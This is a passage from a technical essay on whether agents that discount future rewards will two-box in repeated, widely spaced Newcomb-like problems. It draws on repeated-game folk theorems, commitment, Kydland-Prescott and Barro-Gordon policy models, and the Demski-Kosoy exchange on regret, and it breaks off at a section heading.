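At δ = 0.99 a day, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 days. Hutter, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this halving time the effective horizon of an exponential discounter. T* is exactly one such period if M = 10 and k = 5, and almost ten with the standard sums, since halving ten times divides by 1,024. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines effective horizons more generally, as the period that contains all but a fraction ε of the total weight an agent gives to rewards from now on. For an exponential discounter this is ln(1/ε)/ln(1/δ), rounded up, which is T* if ε = k/M. With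 the standard sums, an exponential discounter therefore two-boxes if the next meeting lies beyond the period that contains 99.9% of that weight.

Because T* depends on the logarithm of M/k, even a billion dollars in the opaque box would only double T*, to about 1,375 days. A less reliable predictor lowers T*. If one-boxing today raises the probability of a full box next time by only q, the agent compares k with q·D(T)·M, and T* falls to about 618 days when q = ½.

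The agent's preference for two-boxing can be slight even when the sums it loses are large. Suppose the meetings are 700 days apart and the agent starts with a full box. It values always one-boxing at about $1,000,881 and always two-boxing at about $1,001,001. So it two-boxes for an advantage of $120, although it will then get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 at every meeting after the first.

### A predictor that never forgives

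To test whether the agent two-boxes only because this predictor forgets so quickly, we can replace it with one that fills the opaque box until the agent first two-boxes and leaves it empty ever after. An agent that has two-boxed once gains nothing from one-boxing later, so it will collect k at every later meeting, whereas an agent that always one-boxes will collect M each time.

Let S = D(T) + D(2T) + D(3T) + … be the total weight of all the later meetings. One-boxing for ever is at least as good as two-boxing now if

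(M − k)·S ≥ k.

For an exponential discounter, S = δ^T/(1 − δ^T). Substituting this and simplifying gives δ^T ≥ k/M, which is the same threshold as before.

A permanent punishment deters an exponential discounter no better than a temporary one, because the agent faces the same comparison at every meeting. If it won't give up k today to fill the next box, it won't do so next time either, so its boxes stay empty even when the predictor is willing to forgive.

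More complicated record predictors can't do much better. No meeting pays more than M + k, so everything after today is worth at most (M + k)·S to the agent. At δ = 0.99 and a spacing of 688 days, this is about $995, so the agent would take the $1,000 in front of it even if the predictor could arrange the best possible future for a one-boxer and the worst for a two-boxer.

The two thresholds differ when discounting isn't exponential. For a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 a day, D(T) = 0.7 × 0.99^T. With the standard sums, the thresholds are nearly equal, at about 652 days. With M = 10 and k = 5, the agent two-boxes when the problems are more than about 33 days apart if the predictor looks only at the last choice. Against the unforgiving predictor, permanent one-boxing remains worthwhile up to about 53 days.

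Between these two spacings, the agent's choice against the unforgiving predictor depends on what it expects to do later. At 40 days, one more full box is worth 4.68 to it now, less than the 5 it would give up by one-boxing, while a clean record forever is worth 7.07. So the agent will one-box if it expects to one-box at all later meetings. If it expects to two-box next time, it will two-box today, because a clean record would bring it only one more full box.

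Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, count a strategy as an equilibrium if nobody can gain by departing from it once, assuming everyone's later selves will keep to it. Both patterns in the 40-day example pass this test. For an exponential discounter, the two conditions coincide, so both patterns can pass only exactly at the threshold.

### The same threshold in repeated games

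The unforgiving predictor behaves like an opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used this kind of threat to show that players who discount little enough can indefinitely sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single game. They do so by threatening to revert to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger result for two players. If they are patient enough, harsher punishments let them sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the other could hold them down to.

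How patient players must be to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with permanent punishment, the discount factor per round must be at least a certain fraction. This fraction is the one-round gain from defecting divided by the drop in payoff when the punishment starts. In Lewis's version of the game, a player who defects gains k, and their payoff then falls from M + k to k, so the fraction is k/M. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which both players must defect in every round if the discount factor is below ½, while at exactly ½ many other equilibria appear, including permanent cooperation. The predictor with M = 10 and k = 5 has the same cut-off, because δ^T = ½ at the break-even spacing.

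Demski's argument applies the familiar theory of cooperation in the opposite direction. Obara and Park note that a high discount factor per round can mean either that the players are patient or that they play often. Demski keeps the agent's patience fixed and makes the rounds rare, which lowers the discount factor per round.

In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) tested something close to this in a laboratory experiment. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, making all their decisions in one sitting but receiving the payoffs of successive rounds over an extended period. People paid weekly cooperated more than people paid monthly, and people also cooperated more when Kim delayed the first payment as well. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts this second result, because when the gain from defecting also arrives late, β reduces the weight of both sides of the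 comparison and cancels out. In the Newcomb-like problem, the same delay would raise the 652-day threshold to the exponential discounter's 687 days. Kim spaced out the payments and not the decisions, but in the theory it is the reward's delay that should matter.

The analogy with repeated games is imperfect because a record predictor has no interests. Much of the difficulty in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof comes from making punishment worthwhile for the punisher, who must fear being punished for not carrying it out. A record predictor follows its rule regardless, which also makes the effect of patience simpler. According to Obara and Park, Chade et al. (2008) found in *Repeated games with present biased preferences* that the range of equilibrium payoffs in infinitely repeated games between quasi-hyperbolic discounters doesn't always widen as β or δ rises. But against either of the record predictors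 above, a higher β or δ can only strengthen the case for one-boxing.

The difference matters most when the meetings come to an end. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, both players will defect in that round. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect in every earlier round. Demski expected a similar unravelling against a predictor that can foresee the last defection, but a record predictor can't. An exponential discounter whose meetings are closer together than T* will two-box at the last one and one-box at all the others, because one-boxing at the second-last meeting still fills the last box.

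### Whether the claim holds for any discount function

If the predictor looks only at the last choice, Demski's claim requires only that the weight D(T) drop below k/M at some spacing, which happens for every function that falls towards zero. The claim fails for an agent that doesn't discount at all, since D(T) is then 1 at every spacing and the agent always gives up $1,000 for a later million. It also fails for an agent whose D(T) levels off above k/M. For example, an agent that never values a future reward at less than 1% of a present one will always one-box for the standard sums, because the next million is always worth at least $10,000 to it.

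A predictor with a longer memory puts more at stake than the next box, so the total weight S has to become small too. A sufficient condition is that D is decreasing and has a finite integral, meaning that the area under its curve is some finite number I. Because D is decreasing, its value throughout the interval from (n − 1)T to nT is at least D(nT). The area under the curve over that interval is therefore at least T·D(nT). Adding up all the intervals gives T·S ≤ I, or

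S ≤ I/T.

As T grows, the total weight of the future after today approaches zero. That future is worth at most (M + k)·S, so two-boxing is the better choice at every meeting once T is greater than (1 + M/k)·I. This holds for every record predictor, whatever the agent expects to do later.

The bound is far from tight. For δ = 0.99 a day, I is about 99.5 days and the formula gives about 99,600 days, although 688 are enough. But the bound holds for every decreasing function with a finite integral, so it proves Demski's claim for most of the functions in use.

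Hyperbolic discounting is the main exception. The area under 1/(1 + κt) up to time t is ln(1 + κt)/κ, which grows without limit. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, of the commonly used discount functions, only this one has an infinite sum. Spacing out the meetings doesn't help. Since 1 + κnT is never more than n(1 + κT),

S ≥ (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) / (1 + κT),

and the series in brackets has no finite sum. If the predictor never forgives and the meetings never end, S is infinite at every spacing, and no spacing is wide enough to make two-boxing better than one-boxing for ever.

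| Discount function | Spacing beyond which two-boxing is better, if the predictor expects the last choice again | The same, if the predictor never forgives and the meetings never end |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 a day | 687 days | 687 days |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 a day | 652 days | 652 days |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.01 a day | 99,900 days | No spacing is enough |
| Hyperbolic raised to the power 1.1, κ = 0.01 a day | About 53,300 days | About 455,000 days |
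| Full weight for everything less than H days away, none beyond | H days | H days |
| No discounting | No spacing is enough | No spacing is enough |

The figures are for M = $1,000,000 and k = $1,000. The last column compares two-boxing now with one-boxing at every meeting, so it assumes an agent that one-boxes today will keep doing so.

The hyperbolic exception is mathematically sound, but it depends on the future being literally endless. One-boxing forever and two-boxing forever both have infinite value to this agent, so we can compare only the running totals. If the meetings are a million days (about 2,700 years) apart, the one-boxer's total overtakes the two-boxer's after about 12,500 meetings, or 34 million years. Lattimore and Hutter avoid such comparisons by allowing discount functions with infinite sums only in environments where the rewards eventually dwindle. They also suggest raising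 the hyperbolic function to a power slightly above 1, which makes its sum finite and restores Demski's claim, as the fourth row of the table shows.

With a finite number of meetings, the ordinary hyperbolic function behaves as Demski said, and the threshold is 99,900 days even if the predictor never forgives. The agent will take both boxes at the last meeting. At the one before, a clean record would gain it only one more full box, which it values at less than $1,000 if the meetings are more than 99,900 days apart, so it takes both boxes there too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier meeting, back to the first, because the agent foresees its own later choices even though the predictor doesn't.

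An agent that fails to foresee its own later two-boxing would one-box at wider spacings. With ten meetings still to come, a hyperbolic discounter that expected to one-box at all but the last would one-box today at any spacing up to about 293,000 days. At a later meeting, with fewer left, it would change its mind and two-box.

Even with endless meetings, a hyperbolic discounter may two-box every time. If it expects to two-box at all later meetings, it has no reason to one-box today at any spacing above 99,900 days. At such spacings, permanent one-boxing and permanent two-boxing are both stable, as in the 40-day example, so wide spacing always allows consistent two-boxing but doesn't guarantee it. Economists have found similar results for people with such preferences. *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* extends Fudenberg and Maskin's results to agents whose discounting is steepest over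 the near future, and such theorems establish that cooperation is possible without showing that it will happen.

### Agents whose discounting changes with age

So far the agent has applied the same function at every meeting, so a spacing wide enough for one meeting is wide enough for all. This doesn't hold for an agent that grows more far-sighted, such as one that always gives a reward at step t the weight 1/t². At age t, it compares k with M·t²/(t + T)². For the standard sums, it two-boxes only if the wait for the next meeting is more than about 30.6 times its age.

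No fixed spacing T can satisfy this condition indefinitely. If the meetings are 100 years apart, the agent two-boxes until it is a little over three years old and one-boxes for the rest of its life. To keep it two-boxing, each gap would have to be much longer than the one before. An agent that met the predictor at the age of one could next meet it at about 32, and then not until it was over 1,000. Demski's wording allows for growing gaps, since he said only that the problems must be far enough apart.

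The difficulty doesn't arise if the agent's horizon stays bounded. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that the horizon stays bounded at every age for consistent discounters whose weights decay faster than a geometric sequence. If each step's weight is at most λ times the one before, for some fixed λ below 1, a reward T steps away has at most λ^T times the weight of a present one. If the predictor looks only at the last choice, a spacing of ln(M/k)/ln(1/λ) steps is then wide enough for the agent's whole life.

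The agent that counts every reward in full until a fixed date and ignores everything afterwards one-boxes at each meeting as long as another will follow before that date. Spacing makes it two-box every time only in the trivial case where the problems are so far apart that it meets just one of them.

### What has to happen during the wait

The spacing argument assumes that the agent discounts by elapsed time. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor usually applies once per step, and the designer decides what counts as a step. If the agent takes a step every day, it multiplies the value of the next million by 0.99 for each of 688 idle days. If the designer instead counts only the meetings as steps, the next million is worth $990,000 to the agent whether it arrives tomorrow or in a thousand years, so the agent one-boxes however far apart the meetings are.

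Which description is right depends on why the agent discounts. If it discounts because it could be destroyed on any day, the risk accumulates during the wait and spacing matters. The idle days add no risk if it could be destroyed only while making a decision. Lattimore and Hutter also mention interest as a reason for exponential discounting, and interest accumulates during idle time. But a million dollars that earned interest in the opaque box at the agent's discount rate would keep its full present value, however long the wait. The argument therefore works only if M and k stay the same, or at least if M grows more slowly than the agent discounts.

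The predictor must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Demski remarked in his exchange with Kosoy that the scenario needs a predictor of "carefully tuned strength", and the algebra shows how narrow the range is. If the predictor ignored the agent's record altogether, one-boxing would gain nothing at any spacing and the agent would have no future million to discount. If instead the predictor could also anticipate today's choice to some extent, the opaque box would be full more often when the agent one-boxes, by some margin c. A value-based learner would credit one-boxing with an immediate gain of c·M, and against a predictor that otherwise expects the last choice again it would two-box only if

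c·M + D(T)·M < k.

For the standard sums, the 0.1-percentage-point margin that matters in a single round also makes this impossible at every spacing. A strict causal decision theorist would disregard c, so the restriction applies to learners and to agents that follow evidential decision theory.

Demski's claim takes the discount function and the two sums as given and then finds a spacing at which the agent two-boxes every time. Such a spacing exists for every exponential discounter, but it depends on the agent's patience, and at any fixed spacing a patient enough agent will one-box. With ten years between meetings, for example, an exponential discounter one-boxes for the standard sums if its δ is above about 0.9981 a day. The folk theorems instead fix the game and then make the players more patient, as does Kosoy, who prefers to study how agents behave as δ approaches 1. Their results don't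 contradict Demski's claim, because they hold the spacing constant while patience increases.

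## When the choices are dynamically inconsistent

An agent that takes both boxes at every meeting isn't necessarily inconsistent. If it planned to do so from the start, its earlier and later preferences agree, however little it earns. Demski called the agent dynamically inconsistent because at each meeting it wants to two-box now but to one-box at later meetings. Whether an exponential discounter has that second preference depends on what the predictor can see.

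### Plans against a record predictor

Suppose again that the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice and ignores everything else. The agent two-boxes today if D(T) is less than k/M. It can also decide today what it would like to do at the next meeting. Two-boxing there would bring it k at time T, and one-boxing would bring it an extra M at time 2T. So it plans to two-box next time if

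D(2T)/D(T) < k/M.

For an exponential discounter, D(2T)/D(T) equals δ^T, which is also D(T), so it judges the next meeting as it judges this one. With δ = 0.99 a day and 700 days between meetings, it two-boxes today, plans to two-box in 700 days, and follows that plan. Giving the predictor a longer memory does not change this, because the predictor's record is part of the history. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers every environment in which the history and the present action determine the reward.

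A hyperbolic discounter does change its mind. With κ = 0.01 a day and meetings 100,000 days apart, it values the next million at $999 and takes the $1,000 instead. But today it gives a reward at the meeting after next about half the weight of one at the next meeting, so it plans to give up $1,000 at the next meeting to get a million at the following one. When the next meeting comes, it takes both boxes again. For this function, D(2T)/D(T) is above ½ at every spacing, so the agent always plans to take only one box next time if k is less than half of M.

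The quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 a day plans to one-box at the next meeting and then two-boxes only when the meetings are between about 652 and 687 days apart. At 670 days, the next million is worth $833 to it now, less than the $1,000 it would give up by one-boxing, so it two-boxes. When it plans for the next meeting, β reduces the weight of both sums equally and cancels out. The million that follows that meeting is then worth $1,190 at that meeting, more than the $1,000, so the agent plans to one-box. At shorter spacings it one-boxes as planned, and at longer ones it two-boxes as planned.

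These reversals are the ones Strotz described, and they come from the shape of the discount function. Demski's claim therefore fails against a pure record predictor for exponential discounters, the agents his argument depends on. But in his post the predictor knows about as much about the agent's behaviour as the agent does, so it can respond to more than past choices.

### Adding a predictor that sees commitments

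Suppose the predictor keeps its old rule unless the agent has visibly committed itself, in which case it predicts that the agent will keep the commitment. The agent has just two-boxed and is considering whether to bind its choice at the next meeting, at time T. If it binds itself to one-box, it will collect M at that meeting; otherwise it will find the opaque box empty and collect k. Both sums arrive at time T, so the agent compares D(T)·M with D(T)·k, and D(T) cancels. Binding itself to one-box is therefore worth M/k, or a thousand, times as much as not binding itself, for any discount function with D(T) > 0.

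When the agent comes to choose, the boxes are already prepared, and taking both adds k, as in any single round. If the rounds are far apart, the discounted value of the next box is too small to make up for giving up k. The agent will therefore use any loophole it finds in its commitment.

If δ = 0.99 a day, the meetings are 700 days apart, and today's opaque box is empty, then a million at the next meeting is worth about $880 today. A million at every future meeting, including the next, is worth about $881 in total.

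| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Two-box at every meeting | $1,000.88 |
| One-box at every meeting | $881 |
| Two-box today and one-box at every later meeting, with no visible commitment | $1,000.78 |
| Two-box today and visibly bind every later choice to one-boxing | $1,881 |

In the third plan, the predictor still expects two-boxing at the next meeting, because that was the agent's last choice. The agent gets nothing there, and its first million arrives in 1,400 days and is worth 77 cents today. So the agent prefers to two-box throughout rather than commit to one-boxing in a way the predictor can't see. If the predictor can see the commitment, the million arrives at the next meeting, and binding is worth about $880 more than two-boxing every time. All but 78 cents of this comes from the next meeting.

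If the meetings are less than T* (about 687 days) apart, the agent would one-box without a commitment, but a commitment is still worth exactly $1,000 because it lets the agent take both boxes today without losing the next million. Beyond T*, the commitment's value falls to about $43 at 1,000 days and 77 cents at 1,400 days. It never falls below zero, so the agent will always accept a free way to bind itself.

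We can separate the two kinds of reversal by asking how much the agent would pay for a commitment that the predictor can't observe. The table gives the value today of binding the next choice to one-boxing, for agents that would otherwise two-box.

| Agent | Spacing | Predictor can't see the commitment | Predictor can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 a day | 700 days | −$0.11 | $880 |
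| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 a day | 670 days | $0.16 | $833 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.01 a day | 100,000 days | $499 | $1,498 |

The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents want protection from their own later preferences, so even a secret commitment has some value to them. The exponential discounter would pay 11 cents to avoid a secret commitment, because it wants to bind itself only if the predictor will respond. Ericson and Laibson's general has the same motive when she burns the bridge behind her own army.

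The reversals also differ in timing. A hyperbolic discounter changes its mind as the earlier reward draws near, while an exponential discounter does so when the predictor fills the boxes, however far off the meeting is. Suppose the predictor fills them the night before. A day ahead of the meeting, the agent would still pay about $989,000 to bind itself. A few hours later, with the million in the box, it would pay nearly $1,000 to escape the commitment for that one meeting.

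### The assumption that fails

Strotz's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a plan brings the same rewards whenever the agent reconsiders it. Here the reward for two-boxing changes. Before the prediction, a plan to one-box brings M and a plan to two-box brings k. Afterwards, if the predictor has filled the box, one-boxing still brings M but two-boxing brings M + k.

The theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to this agent. Changing the discount function wouldn't help, because even an agent that doesn't discount faces the same reversal at its last meeting, where no later box gives it a reason to cooperate. Beforehand it would like to bind itself to one-box and collect the million, but once the million is in the box it would like the extra $1,000 as well. In Demski's puzzle, discounting weakens the agent's incentive to protect the next box. Without discounting, that incentive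 would keep the agent one-boxing at every meeting but the last.

Whether the result counts as dynamic inconsistency depends on the definition. Ericson and Laibson's definition compares preferences in each possible state of the world. If asked today what it would like to do next time, the exponential discounter will choose both boxes whether the opaque box turns out to be full or empty, and it will still want both on the day. Its preferences are consistent by this definition. But the definition takes the state as given, and here the state depends on the agent's plan. Under a second definition, an agent is consistent only if it still wants to carry out the plan that was best at the start, and the exponential discounter doesn't. Demski's claim relies on this second definition, which economists also use when they discuss the consistency of government policy.

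### Plans that governments abandon

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that has a single fixed objective and knows exactly what its policies do. At each date it chooses the best policy for its current situation. They showed that it will usually do worse, by its own objective, than if it could hold itself to a plan, because people's decisions today depend on the policies they expect tomorrow.

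In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never build dams and levees there, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the flood defences. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but if people expect the government to allow that, they will invent less.

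The argument needs only two periods. People's first-period decisions depend on the policy they expect in the second, so the best plan has to account for that effect. But when the second period arrives, people have already made those decisions. The government then treats them as fixed and no longer has any reason to consider the effect when it chooses its policy.

In the Newcomb-like problem, the contents of the opaque box correspond to the earlier decisions. They are fixed by the day of the choice, so an agent that decides then leaves M out of its calculation and counts only the k it loses by one-boxing. If the predictor reads the agent's policy, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing in advance also causes the predictor to fill the box, for a net gain of M − k.

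Kydland and Prescott's result doesn't depend on how the government discounts, because its objective can weigh the two periods in any way, provided the objective doesn't change. The result also doesn't depend on a conflict between the government and the public. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, considers the surprising part to be that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, make the same point about taxation, using households that discount by a constant factor. A government that cares only about the welfare of a representative individual will still want to revise the best tax plan later, because by then people have already decided how much to invest. These cases fit Ericson and Laibson's remark, in a footnote, that some dynamic inconsistency has nothing to do with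 time preferences.

In their earlier paper, Kydland and Prescott wrote that the failure is "not due to myopia", because the policymaker considers the effects of each decision on the entire future. In his post, Demski uses "myopia" more broadly and counts the two-boxer's failure as a kind of it.

Kydland and Prescott also discussed the economic equivalent of a record predictor. Economists had usually assumed that people's expectations of inflation follow past prices in some mechanical way. If so, they said, a policymaker could use ordinary control theory, which means choosing the best action at each date given the current state, with expectations treated as part of that state. This matches the result for the exponential discounter, whose plans are stable when the predictor uses only its record. Kydland and Prescott doubted that expectations work like this, because a new administration with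 different priorities changes what people expect before it has done anything. As in Newcomb's problem, it is enough that the public has some ability to predict policy, even if its predictions are imperfect.

The paper simulates a government that doesn't realise that expectations respond to its policy. The government sets a tax credit for investment by the rule that looks best, given how firms have been investing. Firms adapt to the rule, economists re-estimate how firms invest, and the government picks a new rule. In one example, the economy improved over the first two rounds and began to deteriorate after the third. It ended up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. The difference was about as bad as having the variables the government cared about 10% off target on average. In another example, the rules never settled and the fluctuations kept growing. The softmax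 learner that drifts towards two-boxing makes a similar mistake.

### Inflation as a Newcomb problem

*Rational expectations of government policy* (Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter, 1982) presented this kind of policy problem as an application of Newcomb's problem. *An economic Newcomb problem* (Broome, 1989) called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The usual illustration is a government that can expand the money supply. An unexpected expansion raises employment, while an expected one brings only inflation. If people expect an expansion and the government holds back, there is a recession. If they expect no expansion and the government holds back, nothing happens. So expanding is better for the government whatever people expect, but it would rather people expected it to hold back.

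The correspondence can be made exact with a model from Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The policymaker's cost in each period is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm inflation does and b measures the benefit of a surprise. If the policymaker takes πᵉ as given, its best choice is π = b/a. People can work this out, so they expect b/a and the surprise disappears. The costs below are in units of b²/a.

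| | People expected no inflation | People expected inflation of b/a |
|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 0 | 1 |
| Inflation of b/a | −½ | ½ |

Inflating lowers the cost by ½ in either column, just as two-boxing always adds k. Being expected not to inflate lowers the cost by 1 in either row, just as a full box always adds M. The table is therefore Newcomb's problem with M twice k, as in the version with 10 and 5.

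Barro and Gordon point out that the temptation to inflate exists because taxes and other distortions keep employment too low, so that surprise inflation does some good, and not because of any peculiarity in the policymaker's tastes. The discount factor doesn't affect the inflation rate of b/a, since a policymaker who can't commit takes present and future expectations as given.

Discounting matters once the policymaker has a reputation to lose. Barro and Gordon suppose that people believe an announced rule as long as last period's inflation was what they expected. If it wasn't, they expect inflation of b/a for one period and then trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains ½ now and loses ½ next period, which is worth ½q today, where q is the discount factor from one period to the next. Since q is less than 1, the policymaker would break the promise,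 and people never believe it because they know this.

This public is more forgiving than the record predictor. An agent with a bad record must give up k to repair it, by one-boxing at an empty box. Barro and Gordon's policymaker regains trust by delivering the inflation people already expect, which corresponds to two-boxing at an empty box. With M = 10 and k = 5, the record predictor deters two-boxing whenever a reward at the next meeting has at least half the weight of a present one. If the public never forgave, the policymaker could keep a promise of zero inflation whenever q is at least ½, the same threshold as for the unforgiving predictor. With the standard sums, the discount factors needed are almost the same, 1/999 with the forgiving public and 1/1,000 with the record predictor.

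The policymaker can still make a more modest promise. If it promises inflation of π, it gains (a/2)(b/a − π)² by breaking its word and loses q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²] next period. The lowest inflation that people will believe makes these equal, which gives

π = (b/a)·(1 − q)/(1 + q).

At q = 0.9 this is about 5% of b/a, at q = 0.5 a third, and at q = 0.1 about 82%. Barro and Gordon suggest that governments discount the future more heavily in wartime, which would help explain wartime inflation. Longer periods would also lower q, so a version of Demski's spacing argument applies to their model. But cooperation in their model weakens gradually as q falls, while the Newcomb agent switches from cooperating to defecting all at once at T*.

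The parallel is looser in other respects. In the flood plain, people decide where to live before the government decides about levees, so the benefits of a firm policy can come earlier than its costs. Discounting then doesn't cancel as it does in the Newcomb-like problem, where M and k arrive together. The public also has interests of its own, whereas the predictor gains and loses nothing by filling the box and does so only because the problem defines it that way. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker's costs reflect the preferences of a representative private person, who gains from a surprise as much as the policymaker does. Everyone would be better off if people could be fooled, but people who understand the policymaker's incentives can't be fooled regularly.

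Economists generally treat the inability to commit as a feature of the policymaker's situation. Kydland and Prescott thought it "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", meaning one that does what is best at each date. They recommended changing the institutions instead, such as by having new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. The government would then choose its policy before most people had acted on their expectations of it, much as if the agent had to choose before the predictor filled the box.

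## Whether two-boxing is a mistake or the agent's true preference

Kosoy's view was close to the economists'. In the comments under Finnveden's post, she wrote that an agent that discounts so steeply "should two-box", because it prefers a small gain now to a large one much later. If it can also commit itself in a way the predictor can see, it will, and it will get both boxes today and a full box next time. On this view the agent makes no mistake, though it may lack a way to commit itself.

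Demski suspected a mistake but wasn't sure where it lay. One possibility was that the agent's discounting is "wrong" in the way hyperbolic discounting is, which would make the puzzle a question of which discount functions a rational agent may have. He found this plausible but not obviously right. An agent with any discount function would want to make a visible commitment, which counts against this view.

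Demski suggested to Kosoy that the fault might have nothing to do with discounting. The two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it. Demski thought a learner would come to one-box, given the right definition of regret.

### What the agent has to regret

In learning theory, regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what some other strategy would have earned. Demski didn't define his version in the exchange, but the definition affects which choice minimises regret. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy, and the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, one-boxing would have earned nothing, so the agent has no regret. If we let the predictor respond to the change of policy, one-boxing would have earned $1,000,000, so the agent's regret is $999,000. A learner that minimises regret will therefore two-box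 under the first definition and one-box under the second.

Against a record predictor, the case for regret is weaker. Suppose an exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 a day has meetings 700 days apart. At the second meeting, it finds an empty box and wishes it had one-boxed at the first, but it isn't counting the $1,000 it took then. If the agent extended its discount function into the past, a reward from 700 days ago would have about 1,136 times the weight of one today, so the old $1,000 would outweigh the missing million and the agent would have nothing to regret.

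Few people weigh past rewards like that. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls disregard for past experiences "future bias" and argues that it is as irrational as preferring a reward because it is near. On his view, Demski's agent is wrong to discount at all, even though it does so consistently. Most philosophers who discuss the matter agree with him about nearness, but they make an exception for rewards that are less certain because they are distant. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to an agent that discounts only because it might be destroyed.

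### What the first box depends on

Kosoy answered that a one-boxing agent would get less utility. It would do better at the later meetings, but the first one matters more because Demski assumed steep discounting. She added that two-boxing at every meeting beats any strategy that one-boxes at some of them.

Two-boxing is the true preference of an exponential discounter that faces a record predictor, but not of a hyperbolic discounter that two-boxes today while planning to one-box next time.

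Demski's reply assumed instead that the predictor and the agent both have time to think before they first meet, so the predictor is likely to be right even then. An agent disposed to one-box will probably find a million dollars at the first meeting and won't have to wait for it. The table gives the value of each strategy at the first meeting, for a daily discount factor of δ = 0.99, a spacing of 700 days and a predictor that is right at every later meeting.

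| Contents of the first opaque box | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Empty for every agent | $881 | $1,001 |
| Full for every agent | $1,000,881 | $1,001,001 |
| Full only if the predictor expects one-boxing | $1,000,881 | $1,001 |

If the first box holds the same amount for every agent, two-boxing is ahead by $120 and Kosoy's ranking holds. If the amount depends on what the predictor expects of this agent, one-boxing is worth a thousand times as much as two-boxing. Spacing and discounting don't change that ratio, because both strategies pay out at the same times. Demski concluded that the agent doesn't "really" prefer to two-box. At least, its discounting can't explain why it two-boxes.

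This matters even if the first prediction is unreliable. Suppose the prediction responds to the agent's disposition with probability q and is otherwise a fixed guess. When the meetings are 700 days apart, being a one-boxer is better if q is more than about one in 8,300. A q of one in 1,000 is enough however far apart the meetings are.

Demski accepted the other half of the argument, that it "absolutely makes sense" to two-box if the predictor's initial guess is random or fixed and discounting is steep enough. He admitted that he had first described the guess that way. The two agreed about what follows from each assumption. The remaining question was whether an agent could ever know that the first prediction depends on its disposition.

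### How the agent could know

Kosoy thought that the agent would have to learn this somehow, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn and finding that they are usually right the first time. It would then come to believe again that one-boxing fills the box, and so it would one-box. If she is right, an agent that knows enough for Demski's argument to apply to it won't two-box.

Kosoy's answer assumes that the agent can learn from experience how its policy affects what is in the box. The softmax learner that drifts towards two-boxing has plenty of experience with a predictor that reads its policy, yet its estimates never reflect that effect. Kosoy herself said that if the predictor responds to the probability that the agent will one-box, the agent will find this hard to discover by observation. She thought it could still do so with an incomplete model, one that describes only part of how the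 environment behaves, but that the model would be complex and difficult to learn.

Steep discounting also gives the agent little reason to experiment. When meetings are 700 days apart, what it learns at one can help it only at the next, where rewards have less than a thousandth of their present weight. Kosoy explained that she studies agents that discount very little because with steep discounting "there is no time to learn". This is a good reason to find steep discounters uninteresting, but it doesn't show that they are right to two-box.

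Demski had a faster kind of learning in mind. He introduced the long gaps partly as a substitute for a case in which the agent never meets the same predictor twice and has to decide what to do by reasoning about similar but smaller problems. He imagined the predictor reasoning this way too. It would be a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, and improves them the longer it computes. If it has the agent's source code, it can learn about the agent from similar problems without waiting for the agent to act.

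### The last problem

Demski also described a case in which patience doesn't help. Suppose an agent cares about all dates equally, but this is the last Newcomb-like problem it can reasonably expect to meet. It expects no later problem that would give it a reason to take only one box, so it will take both. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and will leave the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 instead of the million a predictable one-boxer would have got.

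If everyone knows in advance which meeting is the last, the losses spread to the earlier ones. Imagine ten meetings, and a predictor that goes by the agent's record unless it can work out that the agent is about to two-box. It can work this out for the tenth meeting, so the opaque box will be empty then whatever the agent does at the ninth. The agent therefore takes both boxes at the ninth meeting too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting back to the first, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

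Without discounting, the agent collects $10,000 over the ten meetings, while a predictable one-boxer collects $10 million. Against a predictor that relied only on its record and started with a full box, the same agent would one-box nine times, take both boxes at the end, and collect $10,001,000. It collects so much less here because the predictor can foresee its last choice.

The unravelling happens only if there is a definite last meeting. If there is always some probability p that another will follow, an agent that doesn't discount is in the same position as an exponential discounter that gives the next meeting the weight p. With the standard sums, it can keep one-boxing as long as p is at least 0.1%. But no similar argument works for an agent that really is at its last meeting, a case Kosoy didn't take up. That case is the most direct evidence for Demski's view that the two-boxer's problem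 isn't its values, since this agent doesn't discount at all.

### A predictor slower than the agent

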